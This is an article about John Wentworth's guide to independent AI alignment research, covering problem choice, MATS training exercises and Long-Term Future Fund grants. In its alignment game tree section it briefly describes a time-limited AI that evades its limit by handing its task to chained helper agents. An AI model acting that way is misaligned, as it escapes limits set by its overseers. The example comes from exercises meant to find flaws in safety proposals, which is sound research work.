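# John Wentworth's guide to independent research on AI alignment and agency

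## The guide and its argument for working independently

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* is a guide to becoming a self-employed researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) safety. John Wentworth, who was one himself, published it on 19 November 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums where researchers publish and debate much of the field's work. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A system has agency when it has goals and acts on them, and Wentworth treats agency as a theoretical question about organisms, markets and machines.

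Wentworth begins with why the field suits people who work for themselves. He then covers what to read, how to choose a problem (with two questions borrowed from the mathematician Richard Hamming), how to make a plan clear to a grantmaker, and when to give up a salary. The grantmaker he had in mind was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which he then considered the best fit for such work.

Wentworth wrote for people who already had technical skills at roughly graduate level, though not necessarily a doctorate, and who wanted to work on big open problems and set their own course. He thought the field had recruited people who were too young. Its recruits came mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and most were undergraduates, who had no other career to leave, would work for very little, and had not yet learned to oversell their research. But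 broad technical knowledge takes years to acquire, so Wentworth hoped to reach postgraduates and adjunct professors, especially those who had read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, about ten years earlier. He thought the right reader would obviously be attracted to having no agenda to follow, so he did not try to persuade anyone to like independence.

### Wentworth's position and research

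Wentworth was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things over the following year, and got his first grant in late 2019. He never went to graduate school, though he says in the guide that his undergraduate coursework was a lot like a PhD programme. He had also been writing on LessWrong and working on problems about agency before he quit. He guessed that someone with his 2018 background who knew from the start what they wanted could reach the same point in a few months, but that guess is based on a single career that worked out.

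Wentworth's research began partly with bacteria, he said in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. *E. coli* finds sugar by swimming on while the concentration rises and tumbling off in a random direction when it falls. Biologists talk about the cell as if it gathered information and made decisions, but nobody can point to a goal or a picture of the world in the biologists' equations. Wentworth wants mathematics that would identify goals and pictures of the world in a cell or a neural network. Much of his work concerns abstraction, or which information about a system still matters once the detail is ignored. *The Plan* (2025), a yearly statement of his agenda, gives the example of a gas in a box. After a short time, the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules are the only information that helps anyone predict its behavior. If many concepts are natural in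 this way, AI systems should form them too, and people could search a system's internal concepts for a good target to aim it at.

### The argument from missing frames

Wentworth's case for working independently starts from the claim that researchers on alignment and agency lack both answers and the right frames. A frame is a way of describing a problem that determines which questions and tools seem relevant.

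Wentworth's work on markets gives an example of a wrong frame. He found that a market has no utility function, meaning a fixed scale of preferences, even though coherence theorems appear to imply that it should. The theorems seem to say that any system from which money cannot be reliably extracted acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, and according to the efficient market hypothesis, financial markets have this property. Wentworth gave AXRP the example of a market that starts with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and ends with 150 of each. Its traders might then swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on who got rich along the way. The theorems implicitly assume that this history makes no difference, so looking harder for the market's utility function would not have helped without a different description of the market.

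Wentworth argues that independent research suits an immature field, where finding the missing frames is part of the job. People who join an existing agenda take on its frames along with its problems, while those with no such commitment can form their own view of the field and pick out problems that others have missed.

The last step is weaker than the others, because a researcher can be free of other people's agendas without being self-employed. A tenured professor has much of that freedom, and Wentworth concedes that academics can probably aim most of their research at alignment without leaving their posts. His premises support a need for independent thinkers, but whether those thinkers should also be self-employed depends on how much freedom the available jobs allow.

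Wentworth calls the field "preparadigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when writers on light had no common body of belief to build on, so each felt obliged to start again from the foundations. Each could choose fairly freely which experiments to discuss, since no standard set existed. In their books, they argued with rival schools as much as they wrote about nature.

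Wentworth takes both encouragement and a warning from this. Like the optical writer, the independent researcher has freedom but must explain a great deal, including why these problems matter, why these tools should work on them, and what success would look like. Much of the explanation will rest on intuition, and he advises researchers to trace where the intuition came from without trying to research every claim exhaustively. Those who skip this work will struggle to get useful replies from colleagues, or to get paid.

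One can draw a different lesson from Kuhn, who argued that paradigms win because they do better than their competitors on a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. Optics got its first widely accepted paradigm from Newton's work on light, and it would not have been enough for the competing schools to explain their views to each other better. Wentworth may well be right that discussion is a necessary step towards a paradigm, but a newcomer could conclude that explaining a frame is most of the work. Using the frame to solve a problem that people with other frames care about might persuade more of them.

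Wentworth's guide also leaves out two easier routes. Some people learn from an established researcher, as in MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Others take jobs at alignment organisations. He grants that such people may be formally self-employed, but they have not had to set their own direction. His argument is therefore narrower than it can sound, since he gives reasons why the field has a use for independent researchers, but none for thinking that a particular newcomer would do better alone than under supervision.

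### The case for academia and industry

In a comment on the guide, one reader argued for staying in academia or industry. The reader said that the money is steadier, that a paper at a good conference followed by citations is a sign of progress, and that a supervisor helps researchers develop good intuitions faster. The reader also said that researchers should give the field the paradigm it lacks by working directly on technical problems and solving them.

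PabloAMC (2022), in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, made the same case at length. PabloAMC thought the field could manage with several paradigms, but that with none it risked "building castles in the air". PabloAMC argued that writing papers would force people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that vagueness was keeping out some extraordinary researchers who agreed that the problem was important. PabloAMC was glad that independent researchers could get money but wished they were the exception.

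Steven Byrnes, who had entered alignment as an independent researcher, replied that everyone would like a paradigm but nobody can wish one into existence. The field lacks one to the extent that people are still searching. He proposed deciding for each project whether to work at a university, a company or a nonprofit, or independently, and PabloAMC agreed.

The discussion then turned to who had made progress. Byrnes pointed to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. He said the problem had been well defined for at least two years, and that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the advances. Jaime Sevilla answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two of the most important methods in interpretability more broadly. Neither example is strong evidence for working independently, since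 companies did the work in one case and universities in the other. Byrnes also said that two independent researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Wentworth, were making more progress than anyone in academia on certain concrete problems, but he offered no way to measure it.

This rests on a harder disagreement about whether anyone can isolate a concrete problem within alignment that keeps what makes alignment difficult. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) uses two imaginary newcomers to show how the attempt could go wrong. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets small, tangible results, so he continues and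 his funders keep paying. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

This is a problem for PabloAMC's remedy, because measurable progress is what the process rewards. But Alice and Bob are invented, and Wentworth admits that under his model the easy problems could be the right ones. A reviewer of the post objected that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible prioritisation by tractability. Wentworth's story shows how a field could drift, but showing that alignment research has drifted would take a separate argument about each line of research.

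Academia has become a more realistic choice than it was in 2021. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

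### Whether the field still lacks a paradigm

In 2021 Wentworth described alignment and agency together as preparadigmatic, a claim that is harder to make now. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, because it took one over from computational neuroscience. Researchers in both fields assume that networks represent things and spread those representations over many neurons. Both find out what a neuron does by looking for the inputs that excite it most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959. They also accept similar findings as contributions, such as the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in neuroscience and the "Donald Trump" neuron in interpretability.

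Sharkey has reservations about this inheritance. He thinks interpretability entered a crisis around 2025, in Kuhn's sense of a phase when scientists accumulate results that their methods cannot handle and start to question basic assumptions. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a "feature", the unit into which they were trying to divide a network's activity. He also accepts that whether interpretability has a paradigm depends on the choice of parent field, and that as a branch of machine learning it could fairly count as preparadigmatic.

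A field in crisis also needs new frames, so much of Wentworth's argument still holds. It requires only that the existing frames be inadequate, not that there be none. But unlike the writers on optics whom Kuhn describes, a newcomer to interpretability has methods to learn, known anomalies to work on, and colleagues who would recognise a solution.

Wentworth has also changed his own description. By December 2024 he accepted that some paradigm formation had taken place, but around the wrong problems, and he called his hope for a useful paradigm "basically dead". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with the written specification of their behaviour, but that this improvement is not keeping pace with the rising stakes. Even so, people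 can now measure alignment in existing systems, whereas in 2021 Wentworth was writing about a problem that had largely not happened yet, on technology that nobody had invented. The measures cannot show whether they track the difficulty that worries him.

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that over 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, meaning hands-on experiments with models. This is one person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the guide's picture of a researcher building from the foundations now fits only a minority. Experts disagree about whether that is healthy. The mistakes that interviewees named in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, included too much reliance on theoretical argument and too little independent thought.

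The old description "pre-paradigmatic" still fits the theory of agency well. Alex Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that researchers on the mathematics of agents are still working out which mathematical objects they ought to study. He calls other parts of AI safety "much more like a standard science", since their questions are about existing models. The research group Dovetail uses the term more widely. *Pre-paradigmatic* applies it to both agent foundations and alignment in general, but adds that researchers broadly agree on the problems even though they share no concepts or methods for solving them.

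Altair also says that he can hardly think how an experiment would be relevant to his work, which he compares to Alan Turing's working out what computation is by thinking about it. In a long reply beneath the post, a critic points out that humans and current AI models are both available for testing, and argues that there is little reason to trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about either. Computation may also be a lucky case, since most ideas don't have a clean formal definition. Another reader defends Altair by listing concepts that began as pure thought, including information theory and Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity. The critic answers that these lasted because scientists later checked them. People who disagree about whether a theory needs experiments have no common standard for what counts as a contribution, and such a standard is a large part of what Kuhn meant by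 a paradigm.

Wentworth's latest report on his own research fits this picture. The main product of that research so far is the "natural latent", roughly a piece of information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what those parts reveal about each other. The energy of the gas is an example. In *The Plan*, at the end of 2025, he wrote that one could reasonably argue this is the only rigorous foothold on the core problem to date. He did not yet know what the next one would look like, and called the search "wide open, very exploratory". A reader who had followed the earlier work replied that Wentworth was building a general theory from too few examples, and that natural latents did not look like much progress.

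## Choosing a problem and developing research judgement

Wentworth wants newcomers to have their own view of the field, and much of *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* explains how to form one. He tells them to begin by forgetting whatever clever idea they arrived with. For example, a mathematician who loves category theory might decide to apply it to alignment, then look for reasons why alignment needs it. The reasons may be good, but they played no part in the decision, so finding more of them cannot make it more correct. For Wentworth, all that matters is the process that led someone to choose a strategy, or to keep it when they might realistically have dropped it.

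### Reading and technical background

The next step is to read. Newcomers need to know which strategies others have tried without success, and enough of the field's jargon to explain their own ideas. Wentworth suggests skimming the main approaches and reading more about those closest to the direction a newcomer wants to take. He also recommends some arguments for why alignment is hard. He warns that many people disagree with these arguments, but thinks newcomers should know them well enough to disagree for a reason. Most of this material is on LessWrong, where readers can post a summary or question in the comments and often get an answer.

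Wentworth thinks a broad technical background helps because it gives people more tools to try, but he admits that nobody yet knows the right combination of subjects. He tells people who already have such a background to try working on the problem and see how it goes. Students could do the same in a summer project to get some idea of which tools are useful.

One commenter saw a tension between asking for breadth and for graduate-level skills, since PhD programmes mostly train people narrowly. The first year may be fairly broad, but students then specialise until what they learn is useful only for projects very like their thesis. The commenter, a seventh-year PhD student whose own thesis had little to do with alignment, advised treating only the first couple of years as preparation. Another forum user agreed, and joked that dropping out of a PhD is one of the field's most widely recognised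 credentials.

### The Hamming questions

Wentworth quotes a story about Hamming, who worked at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory. Hamming joined the chemists' table in the dining hall and asked them what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and was not going to lead to anything important, and after that he had to find other people to eat with.

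Wentworth turns this into two questions: "What are the most important problems in your field?" and "How are you going to solve them?" The second is harder than anything Hamming asked the chemists because answering it requires a plan. Wentworth says the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field is having no model of what is holding alignment back or how their work would help. He also thinks clear answers to these questions are nearly enough to get a grant.

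Wentworth expected someone to object that minor contributions matter too, but he declined to argue the point because he thought his intended readers would not be aiming for them. Steven Byrnes, however, was aiming for minor contributions when he took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019. He hoped he might eventually write helpful comments on other people's blog posts. He gave an introductory talk, blogged about some original ideas that turned out to be bad, and then blogged about different ones. He didn't start looking for funding to work full time until about June 2020.

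Wentworth accepted the point. He quoted Byrnes's encouragement to people who could never tell themselves they were aiming for a major contribution, and added that good answers to the Hamming questions are roughly sufficient for getting funded but not necessary. Byrnes also pointed out that people just starting to learn about the field won't have a good model of it yet. The Hamming questions are therefore a reasonable test for someone about to ask for a salary, but a poor one for someone deciding whether to start learning about the field.

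### Using knowledge that others lack

Wentworth warns that people who try to go in a direction that "no one else has tried" usually end up going in the most obvious one, a remark he credits to Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher. He gave his own evidence in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), where he guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, such as training one AI to interpret the internals of another. If everyone starts with the same idea, funders who pay many newcomers are not making many separate bets.

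Common ideas aren't necessarily bad, though. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that these were reasonable directions, but that each was a whole research topic and not yet an idea for solving alignment. Some have also become easier to pursue. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors in MATS, lists using language models to automate interpretability among the directions he would love newcomers to build on. He says simple AI agents can now find a goal that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. A newcomer in 2022 might have dropped this idea because it was obvious, but it started to work within three years.

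Wentworth's remedy is to use one's "Pareto frontier", a combination of knowledge that nobody else in the field matches on every component. His own combination includes systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. If an idea needs only programming, some machine learning and the blogs that everyone in the field reads, he recommends writing it up anyway, but says not to be surprised if someone has already done it.

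He had explained the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World*. It is much easier to become good enough at both proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, and macroeconomic modelling that nobody is better at the two together than to become one of the world's top experts in either. If there are 100 specialties, only 100 people can be the best at one of them, but there are 4,950 pairs of specialties and 161,700 sets of three. (Wentworth's rougher figures are 10,000 and a million.) Not every pair is useful, since few problems call for both table tennis and sprinting, for example. Even a promising pair such as statistics and gerontology gives little advantage if other people have almost the same mix of skills.

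The arithmetic shows that many combinations are unoccupied, but not which ones will help with alignment. Wentworth's advice here is also in tension with his advice to start from a blank slate, because someone who sets out to use biology will tend to conclude that the important problems are biological, much like the mathematician with category theory. It helps that he puts the Hamming questions first, so that the problem can guide the choice of tools.

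Another reader asked what people should do if they have no unusual knowledge. The reader noted that fewer alignment researchers know geology than economics, but that economics is probably still more useful to learn. The answer in the thread was to do an exercise called the alignment game tree early on, study whatever then seems useful, and expect to end up reasonably different from other researchers by default. The exception was anyone studying only machine learning, who should diversify.

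### Research taste

Researchers often call this kind of judgement "research taste". Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Wentworth never uses the phrase in the guide, but much of the guide is advice on taste by that definition. The Hamming questions help check that a problem is worth solving, and the Pareto frontier helps find problems that other people are badly placed to solve or have overlooked.

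Wentworth calls it a very promising sign when the strategy behind some existing work seems obviously wrong to a newcomer, for reasons that would not be obvious to a typical LessWrong user. Relying on this sign alone would be risky, since a newcomer who had misunderstood the work might feel the same way.

### Teaching judgement in MATS

In the summer of 2022, Wentworth tried to teach these skills to his MATS participants, and he described his methods in *MATS Models*. He formed teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". Eli Tyre's term combines "distiller" and "facilitator", and describes someone who can both write up ideas clearly and help two people find the root of a disagreement. Wentworth thinks both tasks depend on keeping an accurate picture of what someone else is thinking. He chose teams of three because someone in a larger group usually ends up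 just watching, and he separated the roles because few people are strong in even two of them. Everyone was still supposed to do some of each kind of work, but the theorist, for instance, had to make sure the mathematics got done when nobody else was doing it.

Wentworth's case for pairing theorists with experimentalists is based on how much information researchers need to find a good theory, since there are a huge number of possible theories and very few are useful. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so finding the one true theory among about a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). An experiment with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit, and it provides a full bit only if half the remaining theories predict "yes" and half predict "no".

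Twenty perfectly chosen experiments would therefore be enough. But someone who tested one theory at a time would need around half a million tests on average. They would almost always get a "no", and would learn only about 0.00002 bits from the first test. Theory helps people find questions whose answers rule out many possibilities at once.

Wentworth concludes that a good experiment should be a way of looking at a system rather than of answering a single question. A measurement with about a thousand equally likely results can provide ten bits of information. His example is computing the largest singular values of a matrix from a neural network, which indicate how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If one value is far larger than the rest, information may be passing through a one-dimensional bottleneck. A researcher may also notice something in the values that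 nobody had thought to ask about.

That second benefit matters more than the arithmetic suggests, because the arithmetic assumes that the true theory is on the list. In a field that lacks the right frames, it may not be, and twenty yes-or-no experiments would then pick out a wrong theory or eliminate them all. A richer measurement at least gives researchers a chance to notice that all their hypotheses are confused.

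#### The alignment game tree

In this exercise, participants list alignment strategies, ways each could fail, patches for those failures, and ways the patches could fail. One group's document, *Alignment Game Tree*, includes a proposal for an AI that works for only five minutes with limited resources. The objection is that it could hand its task to another five-minute agent, which could do the same, and so on. The patch is to make the AI truly value finishing within five minutes, so that any helper agents would lower its score. The next objection is that this requires rigorously defining what it means to care about the time limit, which might be as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

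Once the tree gets too big to manage, participants look for problems that keep coming up. In this document, people repeatedly ask how anyone would know that a proposal had worked, whether it relied on a model of human values or on a chain of AI systems, each supervising a slightly smarter one. Wentworth believed most newcomers wasted years on dead ends or unimportant subproblems, so he hoped they would find such bottlenecks early.

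Wentworth's evidence is that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant arrived by different routes at essentially the same problem, ontology identification, or matching an AI's internal concepts to the things people care about. Christiano got there within months of adopting a similar method, after years on other approaches. This convergence is suggestive, but people who take part in the same discussions can also converge because they share assumptions. When about 15 participants built one tree together in a shared document, Wentworth found the chaos delightful, but many of them complained it was unmanageable.

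#### The conjecture workshop

Participants in the conjecture workshop worked in pairs. One person tried to turn an intuition into a mathematical claim while the other helped, mainly by asking for examples. The helper was not supposed to suggest ideas or argue, since a vague intuition is easily replaced by somebody else's. Wentworth found that almost all helpers were too polite and did not interrupt enough.

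Wentworth's worked example begins with someone planning a party. The host wants ten people in one room on a given night, when each could be doing many other things. If each had 100 options, there would be 10²⁰ possible combinations. The host has to send everyone the same time and place, because the plan fails if half the invitations differ. Wentworth claims more generally that a system can steer part of the world into a small set of states only if its actions consistently "point in the same direction".

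The pair must then define that phrase. In Wentworth's rough version, many of the host's actions must lead to outcomes that score near the top on E[log P′(X)], where X is the state of the world and P′ is a probability distribution over states in which the party succeeds. Each of these actions should favour outcomes that would be likely if the party were going to happen. Finally, the pair "wiggles" the example to see whether the formula allows the same changes as the story. For example, the host could move the party to another night as long as every invitation changed too, so a formula that allowed only one date would be too narrow.

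### What participants got from the training

The summer's training period lasted three weeks, but Wentworth thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. The next cohort met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour at a time. Rohan, a participant, describes that course in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

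Rohan found it a very good experience overall. One of the best exercises was to choose a piece of mathematics slightly beyond one's grasp, learn it and explain it in writing. In another, small groups had about ten minutes to define mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings, and then looked for flaws in one of the definitions. Nobody thought they had found the right definition, but Rohan was surprised by how easily interesting ideas came. Writing answers to a longer set of Hamming questions was also very useful. Rohan still could not make great plans afterwards, though, because he was unsure how to divide time between learning and research.

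The week on experiments was too hard. Participants trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then had to analyse how its error changed as its internal settings varied. Rohan and some of the others did not get very far. An exercise about what one could do with an infinitely fast computer also produced few ideas. On the first day, when each pair had to find something about alignment to disagree on, Rohan realised that he had few views of his own to defend.

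Wentworth agreed in the comments that many exercises needed more time, but said that the conjecture workshop was the only one he had really got wrong. A conjecture usually needs one set of properties to assume and another to try to derive. In the party example, the assumption is that the host brings about an unlikely outcome, and the conclusion is that the host's actions line up. Many participants found a formal definition for an intuitive concept and stopped there, so they had no claim to prove. Rohan found the session exciting but could not think of a suitable conjecture in time, and used a statement that did not really make sense.

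All of this is testimony rather than a measured outcome, and so is Wentworth's impression that the summer programme had saved the median participant about three years. He called that impression very tentative and subjective, and based it on how mature the participants' project ideas seemed to him. But he had also spent several days giving them intensive feedback so that they could predict his objections, an exercise known as building a "shoulder John". That practice might well have helped them impress him, whether or not their ideas were better.

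Other researchers worried about the effect on independence. Radford Neal suggested that a mentor might reject an idea for a wrong reason, and that newcomers used to such rejections would be less likely to notice the mistake. Jan Kulveit thought that too many people had already trained a "shoulder Eliezer" and now thought in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth replied that, for this reason, he normally gave little feedback on ideas and preferred people to practise with their peers. He had also heard participants disagree with him and add that their imaginary John had predicted his answer, which suggested to him that they were keeping his views separate from their own.

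### Mentors, reflection and quick experiments

In the sequence of posts that begins with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda gives a different account of how people acquire taste. He defines taste more broadly than Olah, to include judgements made throughout a project, such as which odd results to pursue and which experiments will be convincing. He compares learning it to training a neural network that starts with poor settings and gets very little data. A researcher may get an answer from an experiment within hours, but it can take months to find out whether a project was a good idea.

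Nanda thinks mentors are perhaps the best way to learn research taste faster, because they can immediately tell a beginner what would otherwise take months to discover. He recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it and, if the prediction was wrong, working out why. Reflection helps people learn more from each project, but it cannot replace the projects. Quick experiments mostly teach other skills, such as running and interpreting experiments, and those skills make taste easier to learn later.

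He therefore tells beginners to put off the question Wentworth asks first. In his guide to interpretability, he recommends spending no more than a month on the basics, followed by two to four weeks of throwaway projects of one to five days each. He says beginners should mostly ignore taste at this stage and borrow a problem from a mentor or extend an existing paper. He also warns that people tend to become confident in their ideas well before they get good at spotting bad ones. A newcomer could easily have firm answers to the Hamming questions without being able to tell whether those answers are bad.

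Wentworth's preferred training is to attempt famously hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several, including the Collatz conjecture and fast integer factorisation, and recommended that others do the same, aiming to solve the problem outright even though they would probably fail. He thought this taught people to look for deep insight and to get feedback from the world sooner.

Both men are generalising from their own research and the people they have taught, and their advice may differ largely because their subjects do. Interpretability researchers can often make a new plot every few minutes, while someone working on the theory of agency may have no quick experiment to run. Nanda's order seems safer for a beginner who can choose either field, because even a badly chosen project teaches some usable skills and takes only five days.

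## Getting paid, in 2021 and now

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* recommended that newcomers seek funding from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which used donations to make small grants for work that might improve the long-term future. Wentworth spent about a day on each application and usually heard back in about a month. He had received a few grants from the fund and knew some of the people who made the decisions, but he called his advice speculative and said that nobody at the fund had endorsed it.

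### How the fund decided

Wentworth's account came from Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. Habryka thought an applicant usually had to write an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy, get a reference from someone the managers trusted, or point to public writing that showed the same understanding. Wentworth uses the word "legibility" for how easily a grantmaker can see that a plan and its author are good.

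Clear applications were rare, partly because people wrote them as if for an academic committee. Habryka wished they would pretend to be emailing him about their plans. Newcomers were also unlikely to know anyone the managers trusted, so Wentworth expected most of them to rely on public writing. Posts and comments would bring feedback that helped with the application. They could also lead to contacts who would give a reference, though making those contacts took a long time, especially outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

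Wentworth said the posts should contain the explanations that any researcher in a field without a paradigm should give colleagues. He also wanted theorists to sketch possible experiments, experimentalists to sketch the theory behind their work, and both to say how anyone would use the results. He advised putting examples before the general explanation, since even technical people often skip dense mathematics. Experienced researchers ignored most posts, so he suggested messaging them directly to ask for feedback.

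Public writing also has problems as a test. One commenter, a 50-year-old independent researcher, warned that many people on the forums care only about particular problems and styles of research, so a good new idea might get little response. In 2023 a software engineer trying to enter the field pointed out that some alignment ideas could also help people build more capable AI, and so was reluctant to publish the very ideas that might have impressed a funder. Wentworth's guide offers no solution to this beyond the other two routes.

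Wentworth expected clear answers to the Hamming questions to keep an application out of the "giant pile" of applications from people who could not explain how their work would help. He guessed that a large majority of people who could give such answers got paid.

He explained why in a comment. He and Evan Hubinger, who assessed applications for the LTFF, had very different views about what mattered most in alignment. They expected to rank applications differently but to agree mostly on which ones deserved money. Wentworth said there was so much money that it made sense to support a project based on a view he thought was probably wrong, as long as the view was plausible. The two men were only speculating, and never compared real rankings. Their reasoning also depends on plentiful funding. If a fund can pay for only its few favourite applications, the differences in ranking affect who gets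 a grant.

### Comparing the advice with actual grants

Wentworth got his first grant in late 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 grant report lists $35,000 for him to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will form many of the same concepts as people. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Hubinger found the project very exciting, but said he would have supported him anyway because of Wentworth's earlier work, as he thought researchers who had proved themselves should have "a sort of tenure". He added that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two established researchers on the theory of agency, were very positive about Wentworth's work.

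In the second half of 2021 Wentworth got another $50,000 for six months of general research. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain that the LTFF recommended this grant to a private funder because such open-ended work might have fallen outside what a charity could fund. The two grants total $85,000, close to the roughly $90,000 he expected to make that year. By then he had a long public record and respected supporters, so his success is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do.

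Two lesser-known grantees in the same reports are more informative. Marc-Everin Carauleanu asked for $2,491 to write a paper on how altruism evolved. None of the managers knew much about Carauleanu, but Hubinger thought the proposal showed good research taste. It also helped that Hubinger had talked to Carauleanu and knew the planned collaborator, and that the request was very small. Aysajan Eziz got $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka had little information about Eziz, but was excited about more people working with Wentworth. Two grants don't prove much, but they suggest that a little-known applicant could get a small grant with a good proposal, or a much larger one by working with someone the managers trusted.

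The managers also considered whether the applicant could work well alone, which Wentworth barely discusses. Adam Gleave, another manager, set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He supported $60,000 for a year of Adam Shimi's research partly because Shimi had a PhD, talked to Hubinger for about an hour a week, and wanted to join an organisation eventually.

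Steven Byrnes did roughly what the guide recommends. He blogged about his ideas in his free time for about a year, then applied to the LTFF, which rejected him. It told him exactly what he was missing, but he had a full-time job and children, so he could only work through the advice slowly. In the meantime people passed his application around, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant.

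The fund's overall figures fit Wentworth's advice reasonably well. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, when the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that received a full evaluation, which implies that managers desk-rejected about a quarter without one. These rates do not refute Wentworth's guess about the Hamming questions, because nobody counted how many of the rejected applicants had good answers, and some were not working on AI at all.

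### How much money there was

"Nowadays, we have money", Wentworth wrote in November 2021. He thought a postgraduate or adjunct professor who could do good alignment research would probably earn more from grants than from their current job. This was clearly true for some people. Gleave mentioned an Oxford PhD student with a stipend worth about $21,000 a year, roughly a third of what Shimi got. But most grants lasted a year or less, and recipients then had to find another.

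The LTFF was less financially secure than the guide suggests. Six months earlier it had written about its "funding gap". It expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million the year before, and had asked another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for $1 million to $1.5 million. This gap is compatible with the guide's account, since Hubinger wrote in the same report that he did not think AI safety was very short of money, and that the fund could probably raise more if it found good projects. The fund received two large grants at the end of the year. Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, then guessed that small donors could no longer support it and that it would depend mainly on large ones.

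This made independent researchers depend on the plans of a few donors. The Long-Term Future Fund later became unsure how much money it would have, and took a temporary measure affecting roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar. After 2023 it also published lightly fictionalised examples of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One example, in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, is a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent research, partly on detecting deception by AI. Someone with a definite topic and some previous work could therefore be a borderline case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a plausible plan was nearly enough to get funding.

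### Savings and trial periods

Some readers of the guide worried that it was too enthusiastic. One said they had once longed for the imagined lifestyle of an independent alignment researcher, and that people in that state could easily make a bad decision. They might lack enough savings or family support, or give up a career that would be hard to restart. Another reader hated academia but planned only to read, write and talk to people until their finances were safer.

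The alternative is to start alongside a job, as Byrnes did. He kept working in industry until the grant arrived, so he had no gap in his income. Not everyone can do this, because some jobs take all of a person's time or energy. The software engineer who was reluctant to publish had a comfortable remote job, but was too tired after work to write anything good. Wentworth also recommended easing into the field while employed, but thought people should go full time once they got a grant, and possibly sooner.

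A reader who had just resigned, with about three years of savings, asked how to find out quickly whether he was suited to the work. He proposed spending eight weeks on the problem and then applying for a grant, and wanted less than a 10% chance of being wrongly rejected. Wentworth thought eight weeks was short for doing anything at all, because some of that time would go on getting started, and suggested 12 to 16. He advised the reader to write up his process rather than focus on his results, which would make a wrong rejection much less likely.

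Another commenter suggested a much quicker test: the reader could skim several research agendas and try to judge which looked most promising and which he could help with most. If they all looked the same, he was probably not suited to independent work, where he would have to rely on his own judgement every day. This seems worth trying before resigning, though someone who has read very little might fail for lack of background.

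### Who pays individuals in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has closed. Caleb Parikh, who led it, announced the decision on 11 August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. When the fund started in 2017, few other funders gave grants for AI safety, but several now run large programmes. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. And some of the grants Parikh was most excited about, including grants to individuals, created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, so he had begun to limit the grants he would consider. Wentworth's $50,000 had run into a similar problem in 2021.

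The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to spend roughly three quarters on existing applications and other projects, and give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, the Centre's grantmaking arm, says the LTFF made more than 820 grants in its lifetime, totaling just under $35 million.

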